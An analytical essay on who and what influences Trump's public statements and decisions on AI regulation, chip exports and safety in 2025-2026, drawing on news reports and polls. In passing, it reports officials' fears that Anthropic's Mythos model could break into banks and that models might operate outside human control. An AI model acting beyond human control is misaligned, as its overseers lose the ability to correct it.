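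Altman met Trump at the Republican convention in Dallas in the week before those posts, and this case fits the complaint about Trump least. That weekend Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Trump rejected a slowdown almost immediately. On the flight home from Ireland, Trump insisted that he wasn't playing down the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), but he took up none of Altman's proposals.

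However, nobody has reported what Altman said in Dallas. He made his public appeal after the meeting and after Amodei's essay of September 12, so he may have talked to Trump about something else. In that case, Trump hadn't yet heard Altman's advice and so wasn't resisting it.

Trump's longer history with Altman is better evidence. Altman stood beside Trump at the Stargate announcement in January 2025. At a White House dinner that September, he told Trump that the industry's investments would not be happening without the president's leadership, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner*. The two were together again in June 2026, as Gioino (2026) shows in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Trump readily agreed with Altman while Altman wanted to build data centres, but twenty months of access and flattery didn't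 help Altman when he wanted to slow down.

The theory that Trump repeats the last person he spoke to can't be disproved if any mismatch can be explained by a conversation nobody knows about. In this case, Sacks, Huang or somebody unknown may have called on Sunday night, so Altman may not have been the last.

### Huang and the chips

Trump changed course several times in 2025 on selling Nvidia's chips to China, often soon after he met Huang. The argument was about which chips China could buy. The H20 was a weakened model Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits, the H200 is several times as powerful, and Blackwell was then the company's newest generation.

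Huang's position hardly moved. He argued that keeping Nvidia out would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, its Chinese rival, and push Chinese developers to build on Chinese chips. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure. The record of his contacts with Trump, and of what followed, looks like this:

| 2025 | Contact | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Huang attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Within days, the government requires a licence for H20 sales to China, which effectively stops them |
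| July | Huang meets Trump at the White House | Within days, Nvidia says the government has promised to grant the licences |
| August | They meet again | Trump announces that the government will take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales |
| October to November | Trump says he will discuss Blackwell with Xi; senior officials object | Trump says they didn't discuss it, then says China can't have the most advanced chips |
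| December | Huang meets Trump in Washington | Five days later, Trump allows H200 sales in return for 25 per cent |

The July and December decisions are consistent with Huang persuading Trump, though other people may have swayed him the other way in the Blackwell episode. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had told Trump the sales would threaten national security.

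April doesn't fit the pattern, because Huang lost the sales despite the dinner. NPR had reported that the White House shelved the restriction after the dinner. If so, the White House reversed itself within a week. The July decision also has a rival explanation. The United States was negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chips were part of that deal.

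Trump's words followed Huang much less closely than his decisions did. Huang talked about keeping the world's developers on American technology, while Trump told reporters in August that he had asked for a 20 per cent cut, that Huang had bargained him down to 15, and that the H20 was "obsolete" anyway. When he allowed sales of the H200, Trump said the arrangement would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

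He had also bargained over export penalties long before he knew Huang. In 2018 his administration cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American parts for violating sanctions. Trump reversed this after an appeal from Xi, and ZTE paid a $1 billion fine. He therefore seems to have a stable habit of treating security restrictions as something to sell, and he set the price when Huang made an offer.

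These meetings are also easy to miss. TechRepublic cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang, who was absent from the September 2025 dinner, prefers to see Trump one-on-one. *‘Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing’* (Boak, 2025) describes Trump attending a Saudi investment forum with Huang and Musk that November, but such public appearances are probably only a small part of their contact.

### Amodei's dinner and Zuckerberg's draft

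Trump and Amodei had never met alone before their dinner on September 27, 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). Thirteen days earlier, Trump had been mocking Amodei online. Constantin (2026) reports in *Let’s go and let’s win* that hours before the dinner, Trump summed up his position as "Let's go and let's win".

When the executives signed the Accord at the White House on September 29, Trump said there was "a lot of commonality" among them, Basu reports. He somewhat overstated their agreement, since Amodei wanted a slower pace and Huang thought the risks overblown, but both could sign a page about audits. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned", which everyone in the room could agree with.

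Amodei apparently did not change what Trump said about the danger itself, since Trump called the fears a Democratic hoax that same day. There is slightly more evidence of influence on remedies. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators on September 12, and Trump accepted them as part of the Accord.

But the Accord came from Zuckerberg. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to the state dinner for Xi the week before, citing an unnamed source. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg pitched it at the dinner and then drafted it.

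Of the five cases, Trump's praise for "tremendous self-policing" is the most likely to be an echo. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. Zuckerberg then suggested that the companies could check themselves, and within about a week Trump praised them for it. He doesn't seem to have made the argument before.

It is less clear that he dropped it. He later told the story of officials threatening an AI executive with jail, which conflicts with self-policing, but he has not disowned the Accord. His administration was still relying on it a week after the signing. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that officials thought outside audits and direct reports to company boards could have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. Zuckerberg had also offered Trump something easy to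 like, an agreement with his name on it that required no new regulation.

### The order Sacks stopped

The clearest example of an adviser changing Trump's mind is an executive order he nearly signed in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House that spring. One senior official called it a "red flashing light", according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-enabled attacks could destabilise the banks. Officials drafted an order under which the government would review the most powerful models for up to 90 days before release.

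Trump was due to sign the executive order on AI on May 21, and technology leaders had come to the White House for the ceremony. He called off the signing at the last minute. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that, according to Politico's sources, Sacks had phoned Trump and stopped the order. The reversal surprised and angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

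Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, according to QOSHE's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026), and AlterNet quotes him worrying that it "could have been a blocker". His remarks closely resemble earlier warnings from Sacks and industry leaders that three months was a very long time in AI and that China would race ahead in the meantime. Wiles and Bessent then pushed back, and in early June Trump signed the version with a review of up to a month.

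Trump changed course twice in about two weeks, each time after hearing from the other side, which fits the complaint about him. But the two sides were arguing about how long a review should last, and he had been saying since 2024 that regulation would make the country lose its lead, which was his stated concern here too. Sacks persuaded him by telling him the order conflicted with something he already believed. In June, The Atlantic's *This Is How America Loses the AI Race* aptly described his position on AI as consistent in theory but much more erratic in practice.

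### Who reaches him

Sacks has been influential the longest, though his job has changed. Trump appointed him the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, and he stayed until March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of him. While he was czar, he also chaired the president's council of science advisers, which he now co-chairs. Its members include Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg. The phone call in May came after he left the White House staff, so his access evidently didn't depend on his title.

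Sacks's departure offers a rough test. If Trump's words followed Sacks, they should have softened after March 2026, and they did. In April Trump agreed that there should be a kill switch. By early May the White House was preparing to act as a "gatekeeper" for powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But Mythos arrived at almost the same time, and a model that could find ways into banks might have worried Trump even if he had heard only from Sacks.

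Other people gained influence as Sacks stepped back. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) singled out Lutnick, who imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and Bessent, whom one source called "a sober actor". Wiles was not normally involved in AI policy, but she took Bessent's worries about the banks seriously. Both of them had met Amodei in April, five months before his dinner with Trump. In Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), a Trump adviser said Wiles was at the meeting to hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward".

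Wiles and Bessent are the hardest advisers to reconcile with the theory that Trump echoes the people around him. From the summer they and other officials met almost daily to discuss the risks, and the attack on Hugging Face reportedly deepened their fear of models operating outside human control. As chief of staff, Wiles would see Trump about as often as anyone does. Yet in September he called that fear a hoax. Judging by the June order, the two could change what he signed, although they couldn't get him to describe the danger as they did.

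Vice President JD Vance is closer to Trump's public line. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that Vance was openly suspicious of why AI companies suddenly wanted to be reined in. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* says a speech Trump gave in July 2025 echoed Vance. In it, Trump called AI "a beautiful baby that's born" and warned against stopping it with "foolish rules". Five months earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

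That does not count as an echo under the five questions. Five months is a long gap, the words are nothing alike, and Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order three weeks before Vance spoke. Vance was at least as likely to be following Trump, as vice presidents are generally expected to do. Vance seems to have taken some risks seriously in private. According to Raw Story's summary of the Journal's investigation, he was among those who studied how hostile governments could use AI against power grids and water systems.

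Trump's critics on the right have had less success. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) describes several coalitions competing for the president's attention and reports that Bannon called the contest over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Trump's remarks include little of Bannon's warning about young office workers.

### His own account

When asked in March 2016 whom he consulted on foreign policy, Trump said that he spoke with himself, "number one, because I have a very good brain". He has given other people more credit on AI. He credited the guests at Sacks's house with teaching him about electricity, said he had asked Musk whether a foreign power could recognise a deepfake, and called Sacks "a great expert", according to a transcript published by The American Presidency Project.

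His most candid account came at the Washington AI summit in July 2025, where he recalled wanting to break up Nvidia before he had heard of Huang. He said he gave up the idea after aides explained how hard it would be for anyone to compete with the company. He told this as a joke at his own expense, with Huang in the audience. The story describes someone who starts with a strong opinion, knows little about the subject, and can be talked out of it.

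Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" from experts. The dinner with Amodei partly supports this, but the range of opinions is narrower than Desai's statement suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described a president who socialises with technology moguls and relishes their support, and few of the people he meets that way want him to stop building data centres.

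### Secret contacts and friendly advisers

Reporters know about some of Trump's conversations because a participant wanted them known. The account of the Dallas meeting rests on one anonymous source, and accounts of the May phone call come from officials who were on the losing side and had reason to make Sacks look powerful. Zuckerberg's allies have a similar reason to credit him with the Accord. Calls after which Trump said nothing new would count against the echo theory, but nobody has a list of them.

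Trump also picks his advisers, and he may have hired Sacks because Sacks already agreed with him about regulation. The two would then sound alike even if neither influenced the other. Anyone who wants to persuade Trump also has an incentive to borrow his vocabulary. If an adviser says "China will win" before every request, Trump will seem to have learned the phrase from the adviser when he repeats it, even if he used it first. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win. If that is true, nobody close to Trump is arguing against his belief in winning, so it has hardly been tested.

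The best test would be for an influential adviser to leave for reasons unrelated to AI while the technology stayed much the same. Wiles, who is no longer chief of staff, may provide a rough version of this test. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. If Trump stops tolerating guardrails after her departure, his tolerance probably reflected her views more than his own.

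## Audience, elections and personal stake

Trump could change what he says about AI without changing his mind or hearing from an adviser. He might be trying to please his audience, win votes, or protect his money and reputation. If he were trying to please his audience, he should sound most worried in front of worried people. If he were trying to win votes, he should have softened his position in time to help his party in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

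### Different listeners

In September 2026 Trump talked about AI to several kinds of listeners within two weeks.

| Date | Listeners | On the danger | On limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Reporters in Ireland | "Negative forces" are bringing up things that "won't happen" | "We can put guardrails" |
| September 14 | Followers on Truth Social | A hoax and a "SICK conspiracy" | The only guardrail AI needs is a strong president |
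| September 14 | Technology executives, by phone | "The whole thing is a hoax" | Nothing reported |
| September 21 | Followers on Truth Social | "More of a Hoax" than climate change | "We will be careful"; prosecutors can step in |
| September 22 | The United Nations | The people who say AI will kill us were wrong about the climate | "We have to be careful", but no "globalist scheme" |
| September 26 | Reporters at the White House | Nothing reported | No "putting on brakes" |

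Trump used the word "hoax" with people he could expect to agree with him. He was milder with reporters, and on the flight home from Ireland he insisted that he wasn't playing down the risk.

But Trump also gave his followers two versions, a week apart. Those posts differ about as much as the first one and his answer in Ireland, so the audience can't be the whole explanation. The question probably matters too. The reporters had asked him about regulation, so he talked about guardrails, whereas on Truth Social he picks the subject himself.

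The same difficulty arises with his remarks from September 2025. On the 2nd he told reporters that fake videos were "a little bit scary". Two days later he welcomed technology executives to dinner as people "leading a revolution in business and in genius" and "definitely a high-IQ group", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025). At the UN on the 23rd he talked about using AI to check for banned weapons, which he thought could do "tremendous good" but carried some risk, as Worthy News' *Trump Calls Globalism a “Failed Experiment” in U.N. Address* reports. He flattered the executives, but the reporters had asked about a video and the UN speech was about weapons, so he had a reason to mention danger on those occasions that he didn't have at dinner.

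Trump's claim that the US leads China in AI hardly changes from one audience to another. In autumn 2025 he told CBS that America was leading the AI race "by a lot", according to Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025). He used the same phrase on NBC in February 2026 and predicted that AI would be "bigger than the Internet", according to the excerpts selected for the White House's *President Trump Showcases Historic Successes, Future Vision in Exclusive NBC Interview* (2026). He repeated the claim to Michael Cohen in August, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, and to reporters in September.

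Trump also tells some audiences things they don't want to hear, which suggests he isn't only trying to please them. At the UN, he rejected binding rules on AI in front of leaders who had asked for them. Borenstein reports that the leaders who spoke after him kept calling the technology "artificial". Trump told towns that refused data centres that they must want to be "backwards and poor".

### What voters thought

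By 2025 Republicans were about as uneasy about AI as Democrats. That year, the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

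The 2026 polls were also unfavourable to Trump's position. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 74 per cent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 13 per cent thought it was doing enough. In a September Marquette Law School poll, about two-thirds of adults said AI was bad for society. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports both results. The AP-NORC poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that worry about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year.

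*Trump and AI* (2026) is the poll that best isolates Trump's own standing. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just after the "hoax" posts. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI. Asked what mattered most to them in AI, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent innovation.

The survey result was probably less bad for him than it looks. Only 18 per cent of Republicans disapproved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent weren't sure. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing "safety", and the question didn't mention China or jobs.

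Other polls were somewhat encouraging for Trump. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, the party's only good news in that poll. In October CNBC asked Trump's most committed supporters, those who identify with his MAGA movement, whether companies should pause advanced AI. Nearly 55 per cent wanted companies to keep developing it while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 per cent wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The majority agreed with Trump that development should not stop, although the answer they chose assumes that regulations are coming.

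Even MAGA supporters tended to oppose Trump on data centres. In the CNBC poll, 40 per cent of them would oppose one within 10 miles of their home and 29 per cent would support it. Among all voters, 63 per cent would oppose it and 13 per cent would support it. So Trump may have thought his base was with him when he called the fear of AI a hoax, but he could hardly have thought so about "let Data Reign", a slogan his own followers had complained about.

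### The midterm campaign

Several Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump on AI. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted a pause on new data centres and slower AI development, so that the government could "catch up". ABC News reports that his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's statements against Rogers anyway, arguing that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the power and other utilities they use.

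The day after the "hoax" posts, Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, was similarly advising candidates to emphasise putting conditions on data centres. Trump had one such condition in his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, updated in late July, under which AI companies are supposed to "build, bring, or buy" their own power so that household bills don't rise. He promoted the pledge in the Cohen interview, which suggests that he knew what worried voters, but later that month he was telling reluctant towns that they wanted to be poor.

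The Republicans then lost the House, the Senate and statewide offices "in red states, from Texas to Kansas to South Carolina", according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). AI probably wasn't the reason. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety had done well. Trump could have drawn a lesson from those results even if AI caused few of his party's losses.

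### Before and after the defeat

Trump sounded milder after the election, in his CBS interview of November 8 and his Shenzhen speech of November 19, but he had already accepted the idea of guardrails. His willingness to work on them with Democrats was new, since in September he had called fears about AI a Democratic hoax.

Voters may have changed Trump's mind about the danger of AI, but he would have a reason to sound cooperative whatever he thought of it. Democrats control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so he can't get any AI law passed without them, including the single national rulebook he has wanted since 2025.

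Much of Trump's message did not soften. In November he still warned against falling behind China, opposed rules that would stifle AI and declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence". In the reports of his November remarks, he does not retract the accusation that the fear is a hoax.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that he was chasing votes. His harshest remarks came seven weeks before the election, and his conciliatory ones came after it, too late to affect the result. He might have hoped that "hoax" would bring out his base, as that kind of language had before. But Basu notes that Trump had also called the affordability crisis a hoax, so he is evidently willing to dismiss a worry that many voters share. He could also have learned from the defeat, but one election is not enough to tell, particularly since he had dined with Amodei and signed the Accord a few weeks earlier.

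### The boom as his achievement

Basu suggests a more personal reason for Trump's tone in September. Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start, but he had increasingly come to see the boom as his own, and he took calls for a slowdown as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The boom also involves many things he likes, including big buildings, a rising stock market and a race that America is winning, and experts are telling him no.

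This fits the way he wrote. He listed the fear of AI alongside his impeachments and the Russia investigation, which were personal attacks on him, and in one of the September posts he pleaded, "Don't kill the Golden Goose". It also explains why he answered a technical warning by praising the president's intelligence.

Pride explains less about the position itself. A president who sincerely believed that AI would make the country rich would also be proud of it and annoyed by people who wanted to slow it down. Concern for his legacy could have pushed him the other way, because no president wants to be remembered for ignoring warnings before a disaster. His legacy gives him a reason to hurry only if he thinks a disaster is unlikely.

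### The family's investments

Trump also has money in the industry. On November 30, 2026, the New York Times reported about ten financial and business links between his family and Nvidia (summarised in SBS News, *NYT*, 2026). He had bought Nvidia shares and bonds at least 80 times since January 2025, for up to $80.5 million, and had invested significant sums in CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company partly owned by Nvidia.

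His sons' links are less direct:

- Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, an investment firm with stakes in SpaceX, the AI start-up Reflection AI and the data-centre developer Crusoe. Nvidia has invested in many of the same companies.
- Eric Trump is chief strategy officer of American Bitcoin, which mines the cryptocurrency. Its parent company, Hut 8, plans a large data centre in Texas that will use Nvidia's chips.

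According to The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026), the Washington Post estimated that Trump held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock by August 2026, and his administration had eased limits on chip sales to China during that period. The range is wide because officials report their holdings in broad bands. His total purchases could overstate his stake, since he may have sold some.

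The investments attracted attention in November because Trump had told Nvidia's board that reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive would not threaten national security. Huang had resigned over an affair with a woman whom American authorities suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He returned, and the shares rose more than 30 per cent in a day. If Trump still held what he had in August, he gained roughly $4 million to $19 million on paper. SBS News reports that he told journalists on November 26 that an earlier fall in the share price had worried him a little.

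White House spokesman Davis Ingle answered that independent managers make all the investment decisions and that neither Trump nor his family can direct or influence them. The trading pattern gives this some support, since it looks more like a managed portfolio than a president picking shares himself. International Business Times' *Trump's New Filing Reveals Nvidia, SpaceX And Tesla Purchases* (2026) reports that Trump disclosed 751 transactions for September alone, including purchases of Nvidia, SpaceX, Tesla and Palantir.

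But the reply addresses only half of the complaint. Even if Trump never picks a stock himself, he knows from his disclosures what he owns, and he knows his words can move the price. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who is due to lead the Senate's investigations subcommittee, calls the links a serious conflict of interest. The reply also doesn't cover the sons' jobs. 1789 Capital says Donald Jr. mostly handles fund-raising and marketing, while Eric has a strategy title.

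Trump's Nvidia stake can be a conflict of interest, and a reason to watch him, even if it never affects a decision. But it is a rather weak explanation for what he says about AI. Forbes put his fortune at $7.3 billion in September 2025, so even a $62 million stake would be less than 1 per cent of it. Nvidia's 3.4 per cent fall on the day of the "hoax" posts would have cost him about $2 million at most. He had also told Logan Paul in June 2024, before any of the purchases that the New York Times counted, that America must lead China in AI. The money might still make him less willing to reconsider, but nothing in the record shows that it has.

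### Tariffs and cryptocurrency

Trump's record on two other subjects gives an idea of what a lasting belief and a real reversal look like when he holds them.

Trump has wanted to tax imports since the 1980s. In a 1989 television interview with Diane Sawyer he called for a tax of 15 to 20 per cent on Japanese goods, and a year later he told *Playboy* that he would tax every Mercedes-Benz entering the country. He was a property developer then and was not running for office. He now mainly blames China rather than Japan, but he still complains that foreigners are cheating America. He has kept this view even when advisers disagreed. Gary Cohn, his chief economic adviser, resigned in March 2018 after losing an argument over steel tariffs.

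Trump believes firmly in tariffs, but his decisions about them have changed abruptly. In April 2025 he announced very high rates on dozens of countries, then suspended most of the increases a week later, after markets fell sharply. His changing decisions on chip exports and on vetting AI models therefore don't show that he has no fixed view of AI.

Cryptocurrency is the opposite case. In July 2019 Trump wrote that he was "not a fan" of Bitcoin and that its value was "based on thin air". In 2021 he said that it "just seems like a scam". In July 2024 he told a Bitcoin conference in Nashville that he would make the United States "the crypto capital of the planet", and two months later his family launched a cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial. These dates are consistent with him wanting the votes, the donations or the business, but also with him being persuaded first and then investing.

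Trump's new enthusiasm for Bitcoin came with an argument he also uses for AI. He said in Nashville that if America didn't embrace cryptocurrency, China would. He made this argument for something he had recently called a scam, so repeating it about AI is not by itself good evidence of deep conviction.

Trump condemned Bitcoin and later praised it, but his remarks about AI contain no such reversal on whether America should build it. The closest is his admission that AI was at first "not my thing", which sounds like indifference rather than opposition.
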